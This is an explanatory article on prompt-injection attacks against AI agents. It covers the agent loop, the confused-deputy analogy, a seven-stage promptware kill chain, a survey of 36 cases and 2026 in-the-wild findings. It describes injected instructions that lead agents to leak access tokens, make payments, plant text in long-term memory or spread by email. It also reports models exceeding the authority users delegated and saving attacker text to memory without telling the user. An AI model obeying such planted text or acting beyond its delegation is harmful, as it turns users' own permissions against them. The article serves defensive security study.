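# Kill chains built on prompt injection against AI agents that run code, delete files or make purchases

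## Agents, injected instructions and attack stages

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file store, a browser or a payment service, that let it do more than produce text. A user sets a goal, and the agent chooses and carries out actions to reach it. Much of the material it works on, such as web pages, emails and files in a shared code repository, comes from other people. Prompt injection means placing text in the model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or the operator who runs the application. It usually led chatbots to give wrong or embarrassing answers, but it can lead an agent to delete a folder or make a payment. Security researchers describe such attacks as a series of stages, called a kill chain, to find where a defender can interrupt them.

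### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details of the working environment and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or parts of words, and the model responds with more tokens. These form either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool request, and control then returns to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

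At each step the model works from the text in its context window, which has a maximum length in tokens. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, because this saves computation. A sentence that enters with one tool result therefore remains in the prompt at every later step, at least until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces the earlier text with a shorter version.

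*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, formalizes this. Before turn *j*, the model receives a context *c_j* containing the operator's system prompt, the tool menu, the user's request *u*, and the alternating record of actions and observations (whatever the tools returned) so far. Everything except the observations comes from parties the agent is meant to trust, so an outsider's text can enter only through an observation.

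Suppose a user asks an assistant to move all the newsletters in an inbox to one folder and leave everything else alone. The first context holds the operator's instructions, a list of tools (list messages, open, move, star) and the request. The model outputs a call to list the messages, and the harness fetches the list and appends it to the context. One subject line is ambiguous, so the model next outputs a call to open that message, and the harness appends its full text. The model then outputs a call to move the message. Forty messages later, it produces a short report and stops. By then, several thousand words of other people's writing follow the user's one-sentence request in the same sequence.

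The harness tags each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some of these roles more weight than others. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text, and the model has to learn to respect them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models learn this. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. In one model, style had far more effect than the tag, and such text scored 88% on the probe's measure of user text and 9% on its measure of tool output.

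Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. A probe needs access to a model's internals, so the measurements cannot cover commercial models whose weights are secret, though nothing suggests that those models process input in a fundamentally different way.

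### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, as it later recounted in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user coined the term "prompt injection". The flaw became widely known in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a passage but followed an instruction inside it instead, even when the prompt warned about such tricks. The next day the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the same name for what he called a security exploit, though he has since credited the earlier tweet. He was concerned that developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to strangers' text in a single string.

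In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. This is direct prompt injection, and the victim is normally the operator, whose rules the user gets around. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker plants text in content that the application will fetch, and the user becomes the victim. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. When a user opened the chatbot in a browser sidebar next to a web page, text hidden from the user on that page would affect the chatbot's behaviour. An attacker can also email the text to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail.

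Indirect prompt injection scales well for the attacker. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

In the inbox example, suppose one newsletter ends with a line asking mail assistants to star the message. When the agent opens the newsletter, that line enters the context window. The attacker now has a foothold, meaning that an instruction is in place but has not yet caused an action. The model may then file the newsletter as the user wanted and do nothing else. If it also calls the tool that adds a star, the injection has worked, even though the result is trivial.

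### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. Programs query databases in SQL, and a careless website builds its queries by pasting a visitor's entry into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command's structure first and passing the entry separately, so that the database engine treats the entry as a value whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a model interface that separated instructions from data in the same way, but in April 2023 he said this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" given the architecture of language models at the time.

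The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine executes instructions separately from storing or looking up data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions, or mark the data for it, but this adds a distinction that the technology doesn't have built in. For example, a job candidate could hide a line of text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it, and no setting would make the model treat the CV purely as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

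David C worries that developers who classify prompt injection with SQL injection will look for an equivalent fix, or buy a product that promises one. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when most sites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches for developers to adopt better habits. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most of their applications.

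Other researchers still compare prompt injection to older flaws. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group it with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, all cases where an attacker's data ends up acting as control. A structural change cured or contained each of the older flaws, but they list the fix for prompt injection as "open". They explain that SQL has a grammar, which a parser can use to keep code and data apart, while natural language has no such grammar. They and the NCSC agree on this cause. Brodt and colleagues separately object that the analogy understates the damage, because SQL injection typically stays within the database, whereas an injected prompt can reach whatever the application's permissions and tools reach.

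Current models seem to have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which strictly separates instructions from data, but this may or may not be permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible, but the proof applies only to models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to change that condition by rotating the embedding of every data token (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model), so that the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in a document. They tested this on models of seven to thirteen billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to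 36% on another. This is progress, but it falls well short of the protection a parameterised query gives.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a further difficulty, because agents often have to act on what they read. *RAISED* mentions a web page that tells a user to enter a code from their inbox, an instruction that an agent should follow. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval contains no command, but it is the attack if it is false. The agent should probably proceed if it is true. An agent that cannot check the claim cannot tell whether it is true, and a rule that ignores all such claims will block honest requests. The paper describes its impossibility argument as informal,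 and the argument depends on the agent being unable to check. Confirmation from the department head through another channel would settle the matter.

They also ran a test that resembles the inbox example. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, a tool for sending email, but the user's request authorised only reading, so the model should never have replied. It replied in 49.8% of cases when the incoming email made an ordinary request, and in 54.0% when the email falsely claimed that the assistant already had authorisation. The false claim added about four percentage points, so most of the failure came from the model's poor grasp of what the user had delegated. The model dates from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but the result shows that an agent can exceed its instructions with very little help from an attacker.

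### The confused deputy

David C instead suggests the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority, as the precedent for prompt injection. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and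 the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He could find no faulty line of code. His solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user has to supply a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records has no capability for them to supply.

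The hijacked agent fits this pattern closely. Whoever wrote the newsletter cannot access the mailbox, but the agent can, because the user gave it access. If the agent stars the message, it does so with the user's permissions, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or break any access rule. Every check on the way will pass because an authorised program made an authorised call.

David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, while a language model is "inherently confusable". Hardy's story suggests why. His compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output for two known purposes, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An agent's tool calls all come from one model working from one context window, and the call to star a message does not record whether the user or the newsletter prompted it. David C advises judging the possible damage by asking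 what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### The kill chain

If defenders cannot reliably stop injected text from influencing the model, it makes sense to look at what has to happen afterwards for an attack to succeed. The kill chain, a military concept, is one way to do this. US targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrine treats them as a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

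Three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin turned the idea round for the use of defenders. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, were dealing with well-resourced groups that spent years trying to get into the same networks. They divided an intrusion into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching a target.
2. Weaponization: packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
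3. Delivery: getting it to the target by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: triggering the code, usually through a software flaw.
5. Installation: placing a backdoor so that access lasts.
6. Command and control: opening a channel through which the intruder can steer the compromised machine.
7. Actions on objectives: stealing, altering or destroying data, or moving on to other machines.

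Hutchins and colleagues argued that a defender needs to stop only one of the seven stages, because the intruder has to get through all of them. This went against the common view that attackers have the advantage because a single mistake by the defender lets them in. They also thought defenders could use an intruder's persistence against them. Attackers reuse tools and infrastructure to save money, so an attacker with a new exploit may still fail if the defender recognises the delivery method from an earlier attempt. A defender who studies each failed attempt forces the attacker to change more and more of the chain.

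The argument holds only where the attack depends on the stage that the defender blocks. Brodt and colleagues have adapted the kill chain into seven stages for promptware, their name for prompts built to behave like malware inside an application that uses a language model. They warn that attackers may skip or merge stages, and note that a foothold may be enough by itself when the injected text calls for an action the model would ordinarily take. The newsletter is such a case. Its author sends it, the agent opens it, and the agent adds the star, which is the final action. The attack needs no backdoor and no channel back to the sender, so a defender who had prepared for those stages would have nothing to block. Because the harness returns control only when the model stops requesting tools, the attack can finish before the user sees a reply.

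## The seven-stage model and which stages an attack needs

Brodt and colleagues published the first version of their promptware model on 14 January 2026. It had five stages and covered images and sound recordings as well as text. A month later they summarised a seven-stage version in the magazine Lawfare. Its stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. Reconnaissance was new, and command and control had earlier counted as an advanced form of persistence. All seven names come from conventional computer security, where most have slightly different meanings.

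### Entry, escalation and reconnaissance

Initial access means that the attacker's text reaches the agent's context window and gives the attacker a foothold. In an ordinary intrusion, entry usually depends on a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment, whereas an agent only has to read the attacker's text in the course of its normal work.

Privilege escalation ordinarily means moving from a normal user account to an administrator's. A language model has no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They also use it for bypassing limits in the surrounding software. For example, some developers restricted how many other agents an assistant could call while it was processing untrusted text, and attackers responded with instructions that lie dormant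 until a later message from the user. Other authors also use the term for misusing permissions an agent already holds, which requires no jailbreak.

Reconnaissance comes later in promptware than in the Lockheed Martin model, in which the intruder researches the target before sending anything. Once injected, the text prompts the model to identify which files, tools and stored data it can reach, and the results shape the next step. This could help an attacker who plants text on a public web page without knowing which application will read it. An attacker who has chosen a particular product can plan the steps beforehand and skip this stage in the attack itself.

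### Persistence and remote control

Ordinary malware survives a restart by changing the machine, for instance by adding a scheduled task. An injected instruction can survive the end of a session only if it is stored in data that the application will read again. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of this persistence.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in a mailbox, calendar or document store and returns to the context window only if the application retrieves it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, a worm that spreads through email assistants. The poisoned email stayed in the victim's mailbox until the assistant looked up old messages to help draft a new one. Retrieval systems rank messages by similarity to the current query and usually rank recent ones higher, so the chance of reactivation falls as new mail arrives.

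Retrieval-independent persistence uses the application's long-term memory, such as the "memories" that ChatGPT keeps about a user and adds to every later conversation. In 2024 the security researcher Rehberger showed that ChatGPT could save an attacker's text there while summarising a document for the user. The text is then loaded whether or not a later query matches it. Brodt and colleagues say that this form guarantees reactivation, but it guarantees only that the text is loaded, and the model may still fail to act on it.

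Attempts to plant text in assistants' memories also occur outside research demonstrations. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, Microsoft's Defender research team reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft reported the practice in February 2026 and named it AI Recommendation Poisoning.

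Command and control lets an attacker change the instructions after the attack has begun. Conventional malware does this by connecting to a server that the attacker runs. In promptware, an instruction that persists makes the application fetch new instructions from the internet, which the attacker can change. Brodt and colleagues therefore say that the application must be able to fetch outside data and that the first instruction must persist. If it doesn't persist, nothing will make the application check for new instructions.

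Brodt and colleagues know of only two attacks that achieved remote control through prompts alone. Rehberger's ZombAI demonstration of October 2024 planted the standing instruction in ChatGPT's memory. In the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, which Varonis Threat Labs described in January 2026, the instruction lasted only for the session. Brodt and colleagues count this as "session-scoped" persistence, although they define persistence as survival across sessions. Judging by Reprompt, the foothold for remote control may need to last only until the next fetch, which could be minutes away.

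### Spread and the final action

Lateral movement is the spread of an attack to other agents, applications, users or systems. Ordinary malware spreads by exploiting network flaws or stealing credentials. Promptware spreads through connections that people set up for convenience, such as shared documents, email and an assistant's permission to open other applications.

Some of this spread stays on one device. In a 2025 demonstration by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, a poisoned calendar invitation led Google Assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the user. Other attacks reach new victims. Morris II caused an email assistant to copy the poisoned text into outgoing messages, so one injection could lead to many. Poisoned text can also spread through a pipeline in which one application's output becomes another's input.

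In the last stage, actions on objective, the attacker carries out the goal of the attack. The name comes from Lockheed Martin's list, where the stage also included moving to other machines. In promptware, the actions include stealing data, sending fraudulent messages, making payments and running code. Running code can start a second, conventional kill chain, because the attacker can then install ordinary malware and no longer needs the language model.

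### The survey of 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied the seven stages to 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026. For each case they recorded the target and the route of entry, marked which of the other stages occurred, and added a short label for the method. They do not explain how they chose the cases or who coded them, and they give no rule for deciding when a stage is present.

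| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

No case had six or seven stages. Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The text gives two five-stage cases for 2024, but the summary table gives three. The case-by-case rows also add up to three, so the table above uses that figure. For persistence in 2024, the text gives five cases on one page and six on another, and the case-by-case rows show five.

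Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown steadily longer. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from the latest period. But most of the increase in the average number of stages came between 2023 and 2024, when it rose from 2.7 to 3.75, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases. In the latest period it rose only to 3.95. They also write that persistence and lateral movement have become standard components. In their data, persistence appears in 12 of the 21 latest cases and lateral movement in eight.

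The choice of cases could explain part of the trend. Rehberger did the work behind 12 of the 36, and Nassi, who helped develop the model, co-wrote three more. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have more reason to publish a new kind of chain than another short one, while criminals have no reason to add steps they don't need.

A more serious limit for defenders is that all 36 cases in the survey reached a final action, so they show which stages successful attacks used but not where attacks tend to fail. Hutchins and colleagues learned where to interrupt intrusions partly by studying failed attempts.

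### Required and optional stages

Only entry and the final action appear in all 36 cases. Privilege escalation appears in 33, persistence in 17, lateral movement in 11, remote control in two and reconnaissance in one. Of the 14 cases with three stages or fewer, 11 consist of entry, privilege escalation and a final action, and the other three have only entry and a final action. Brodt and colleagues describe reconnaissance and remote control as optional, and note that only remote control requires persistence.

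Brodt and colleagues count few cases of remote control, partly because they include only those in which the control passes through the prompt. In attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and on the coding agent Devin, Rehberger used injected text to get code running and then controlled the machine with ordinary malware. The count excludes these attacks, although their effect on the machine's owner is much the same.

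The number of stages is also a poor guide to the damage. Five of the 36 cases ended with the attacker's code running on the victim's system, and two of those five took only three stages. The theft of $47,000 in cryptocurrency from an AI agent called Freysa in November 2024 also took only three. By contrast, the one case that included reconnaissance had five stages and ended with the attacker disrupting a service and altering database tables.

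What an attack needs depends largely on its goal. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) separates the text of an injection from the routes in and out, and treats the return channel, the route by which results reach the attacker, as a separate component. An attacker needs a return channel to steal a document but not to destroy it, and the paper gives data destruction as an example of an attack without one. The return channel differs from command and control, which carries orders in the other direction. The seven-stage model has no separate place for the return channel, so a defender who works only from the seven names could overlook a control that would stop theft but not deletion.

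### Objections to the model

In *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the five-stage version, the security company Kodem accepts the central idea that an injection is only the entry point. Its main complaint is that the framework is not reproducible. Kodem asks whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and what a defender would see in the logs at each stage. It warns that without rules to settle these questions, kill chains may become "storytelling devices".

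The survey partly supports this worry. In nine of the 17 cases with persistence, the persistence is text that stays in a mailbox, calendar or document store until the assistant retrieves it. An attack that begins with an email also reaches the assistant this way, so an analyst could count the waiting email as delivery instead, which would remove a stage from several of these attacks. If all nine lost a stage, the number of cases with three stages or fewer would rise from 14 to 19, which is more than half. The calendar attack is similarly ambiguous, since opening Zoom could count as lateral movement or as part of the spying.

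EchoLeak, a 2025 attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the problem with the privilege escalation stage. Brodt and colleagues mark the stage as present, but the method they list is only Copilot's automatic retrieval of the attacker's email. McHugh classes the attack mainly as abuse of access Copilot already had, with no need to overcome a refusal.

This supports Kodem's further objection that the model's willingness is the wrong place to draw the privilege boundary. In its review, Kodem argues that the boundary in real systems lies in what the tools are authorised to do, in the sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) and in the points where a person must approve. Many serious failures need no jailbreak, because the language model works as designed and the system around it permits too much. Kodem has since released a product that enforces rules on agents, so it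 has a commercial interest in this view. But the view also fits Hardy's compiler, which had no safety training to defeat and still overwrote the bills.

Kodem also objected that the model began at initial access and left out the attacker's preparations, such as choosing a target and adapting the text to it. The seven-stage version doesn't fill this gap, because the reconnaissance it adds happens after entry. Kodem also called the evidence uneven, with news stories alongside primary research. In the later version, the references for three of the 36 cases are still news articles.

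The review's objection to the word "malware", that propagation depends on workflows and not on replication, is less convincing. Morris II did replicate, although each copy went out only when the user sent the email the assistant had drafted.

Brodt and colleagues respond to concerns about fit by saying that the model is a tool for thinking about attacks, not a rigid taxonomy. That is a reasonable answer for a developer checking which of the seven stages an application allows. An application with no long-term memory and no way to send anything out is safer than one with both, whatever an analyst calls the stages. The answer works less well for the survey, which counts stages and reports a trend in the totals, because the categories then have to mean the same thing in every case.

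Other researchers divide the same attacks differently. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino) proposes four phases that follow an agent's cycle of observing, deciding and acting: corrupted perception, corrupted reasoning, spread to other agents and irreversible harm. Including spread as a regular phase suits the paper's example, a fraud scenario with several agents. It suits the survey less well, because 25 of the 36 attacks did not spread. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts more than a dozen ways of classifying prompt injections and jailbreaks, including by the attacker's goal, delivery route, type of damage and kill-chain stage, and finds them incompatible with one another.

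### Breaking a chain that lasts seconds

Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the injection will get in and to break the chain at a later stage. In the intrusions that Hutchins and colleagues studied, an analyst could do this by noticing something and responding before the intruder got any further. The security company Cyware argues that defenders' use of the kill chain has depended on the time between stages, and that this time is disappearing as attackers use AI to run whole intrusions without a pause. Cyware is writing about attacks on ordinary networks, but an injected agent leaves defenders even less time, because it can read a page at one step of its loop and make the harmful tool call at the next.

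Brodt and colleagues do not record how long the 36 attacks took, but 19 involved no persistence, so each of those had to get from entry to harm within a session. That leaves no time to detect one stage and respond before the last, so controls have to be in place before the injected text arrives. The developer can withhold the tool that the attacker needs, or write a rule into the harness that refuses the call. The harness can also pause until the user approves, which is the only one of these measures that gives a person time to think. For these attacks, the stages are more useful as a list of places to put controls than as a sequence of events to watch for.

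Defenders can still learn from one attack to the next, as Hutchins and colleagues recommended, though perhaps less than they could from conventional intrusions. Their argument relied on the cost of new tools, but rewording a paragraph takes almost no effort. Damianakis and Psounis point out that an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording and still build the text in the same way. But they also sort these constructions into six basic mechanisms and find that real attacks mostly use a few of them, so a defender who learns to recognise the construction may keep some of the advantage.

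### The July 2026 demonstrations

Defenders regain some of that time when an attack persists, because the planting and the harm can be days apart. One of four pieces of research from July 2026 shows this in practice. The four have less in common than The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) suggests. It presents them all as examples of a single flaw, in which the model behaves properly and the failure lies in what surrounds it.

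Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could forge a user's click and start tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's email. Manifold told Anthropic in May and reported that the flaw still worked eight releases later. The attacker acts with the user's authority, but gains it through a forged click rather than a planted instruction. At the security company Semgrep, Paxton-Fear and two colleagues spent about an hour and less than £75 training a freely available model to write code with a hidden security hole. That fault is in the model itself, contrary to The Next Web's summary.

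The third study, by the security company PromptArmor, tracked changes to connectors rather than describing an attack. Connectors are the links that give ChatGPT and Claude access to services such as Gmail and Slack. Of the 2,517 tracked, 931 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, and the number of its tools that can destroy data rose from zero to four. If the agent's permissions limit the final action, that limit can rise after the user has approved the connection.

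Only the fourth is a prompt-injection chain. Researchers sent an email from an account they controlled to an inbox they had connected to a personal agent. The message passed the normal spam filters, and the agent read it. The Next Web reports that in more than half of the tests, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. Callahan's *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* gives a success rate of 87.5% for what appears to be the same research. The two figures may cover different things, such as different agents or steps of the attack.

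In the seven-stage model, the attack achieved entry and retrieval-independent persistence, and the final action could follow in any later session. Until then, a defender could find the text saved in memory and delete it, which is impossible when an attack finishes within one session. But someone would have to inspect the memory, and the agent had given the user no reason to do so.

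## How an instruction gets in and borrows the agent's authority

According to Brodt and colleagues, the first stage begins when the attacker acts, such as by altering a website or sending a calendar invitation, and ends when the malicious instruction is in the target application's context window. The attacker has no foothold until then, so a poisoned page that no agent has opened is an unfinished first stage. If an agent opens the page but disregards the instruction, the attacker has had a foothold and gained nothing from it.

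Whether injected text reaches the model depends partly on how the harness prepares what it fetches. A harness that gives the model a web page's raw source includes text that visitors never see, such as comments in the code or white words on a white background. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, studied GitHub, the main site where programmers share and discuss code. Most agents there receive the raw version of each post, so a project maintainer's agent can read text that the maintainer doesn't see. Brodt and colleagues add that images and sound recordings can also carry instructions if the model accepts them as input.

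### Three routes in

The attacker can leave the text on a page and wait for an agent to fetch it. One page may reach many agents, but the attacker does not know which ones will come or what tools they will have. The attacker can make visits more likely by getting the page to show up in search results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, describes a site that posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. Its operator filled the page with search terms about installing the software and fixing its errors, so that an agent looking for help with a coding problem was more likely to find it.

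An attacker who sends a message can choose the victim. Emails, calendar invitations and customer enquiry forms deliver a stranger's text to someone else's agent, often before the user has asked the agent to look at anything. On GitHub, anyone with an account can file an issue (a fault report or change request), and some projects start an agent automatically whenever one arrives. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In an invisible comment, they instructed the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy the project's access token to a place from which it could leak.

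Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks of this general kind in issues and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In one in five, the attacker named the target agent's real tools or output fields, and so had evidently read the project's public configuration first. Kodem criticised the promptware model for leaving out this preparation.

A tool's description is part of the agent's prompt, so whoever writes it can also give the agent instructions. The same applies to skill files, which contain instructions that a user adds to teach an agent a task. The formal account in *RAISED* treats the tool menu as trusted and assumes that outsiders can inject instructions only through tool results, so it does not cover instructions that arrive in these ways.

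In about a third of the 36 cases surveyed by Brodt and colleagues, the instruction arrived as a message, and in only two did it arrive with an add-on. In April 2025 researchers showed that a malicious server could steal users' conversations through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In January 2026 a skill file caused Anthropic's Claude Cowork to give away a user's files. The survey omits the 2025 Amazon Q case, in which an attacker got deletion instructions into an official release of the coding assistant.

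### What researchers have found on the open web

Several groups searched for injections in 2026, and nearly all of them counted planted text. A web crawler can find an instruction on a page, but it cannot detect whether an agent has read the page or followed the instruction. These searches therefore measure how often attackers begin the first stage, but provide little evidence of how often they complete it.

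In April, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Google used software to find known phrases, its Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and human reviewers to check the results. Most raw matches were harmless, because papers and blog posts about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use. The rest included pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A smaller group was meant to steal data or destroy files.

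Google found 32% more text in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not give the number of pages, so the rise could be a handful of new pages or thousands. It saw little use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and it thought an instruction to delete all of a user's files was unlikely to work. It still expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases will miss unusual ones.

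Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages were on 285 hosts, and in about 80% of cases the site's own operator had placed the text. When they added injections found through two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total, and the most common was a request for random numbers.

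They also tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. Smaller models obeyed in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These successes were limited in kind, because the models were only writing summaries and had no tools to misuse.

Security companies have described individual pages in more detail. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, presents twelve cases of planted text. In one, hidden text on two sites instructed agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In April, Sewani described the PayPal instruction on one of those sites in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint. Google's report, released the same week, contains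 no PayPal case. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the Google and Forcepoint reports and credited the PayPal case to Forcepoint, but Unit 42 had published it first.

Sewani takes the exact sum and the step-by-step directions as signs of an attack ready for use. That may be right, but the PayPal account has the same name as one of the two sites, which would be careless for a thief, so it may be a prank. Several of Forcepoint's other finds also look more like jokes or experiments. One asks for a poem about corn, and another tries to get the word "cows" into summaries. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the evidence is the source code of ten pages, with no record of an agent acting on the instructions.

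Unit 42 rates the severity of a prompt injection by the action requested, because it has little information about which techniques succeed. A comment with an instruction for an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has read it. Such instructions made up 14.2% of the aims that Unit 42 recorded in its monitoring data, and requests for irrelevant output made up 28.6%, but it does not give the total number of aims recorded. It also found a page for a product scam with 24 separate attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it, but knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use.

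Zscaler also tested an agent on the fake documentation site. The site claimed that developers needed a $3 licence key to clear an error, and hidden text directed agents to pay for it. Zscaler gave its agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, in a sandbox with no real money. Of the 26 models tested, four paid: two Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There is no evidence that any agent paid outside the sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but every transfer was larger than the amount the site requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. Zscaler's report does not show any financial losses, but the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent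 Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists them as a result of the campaigns.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account that linked to nine similar sites. Unit 42 had reported one of them, a page selling running shoes, as a separate case in March. The PayPal page also appears in more than one company's report, so adding the companies' findings together would overstate the number of attackers.

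In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on criminal tools for prompt injection, drawing on research by the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes sellers on closed forums who offer programs that write injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month. An offer for sale is weaker evidence of a successful attack than planted text is. Proofpoint has not seen regular or large-scale use of the technique, and suspects that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. It also doubts that an agent would read the injected text in one of the PDFs, because of where the tool put it.

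GitHub is a better place to look for serious attempts, because agents there often hold access tokens and can run commands. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. Over the four months of their main sample, hidden text addressed to AI agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 finds per million new posts. But the largest and fastest-growing part of it was text that projects had written for their own agents, so the growth is weak evidence of a rise in attacks. When they replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed the invisible comments from the posts, no model carried out any.

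### From foothold to tool call

An injected instruction takes effect when the model requests a tool call it would not otherwise have made. The harness runs the call with the permissions of the user or operator, so the attacker needs no access of their own to whatever the tool can reach. The Tymshare customer who had the compiler overwrite the bills borrowed authority in the same way.

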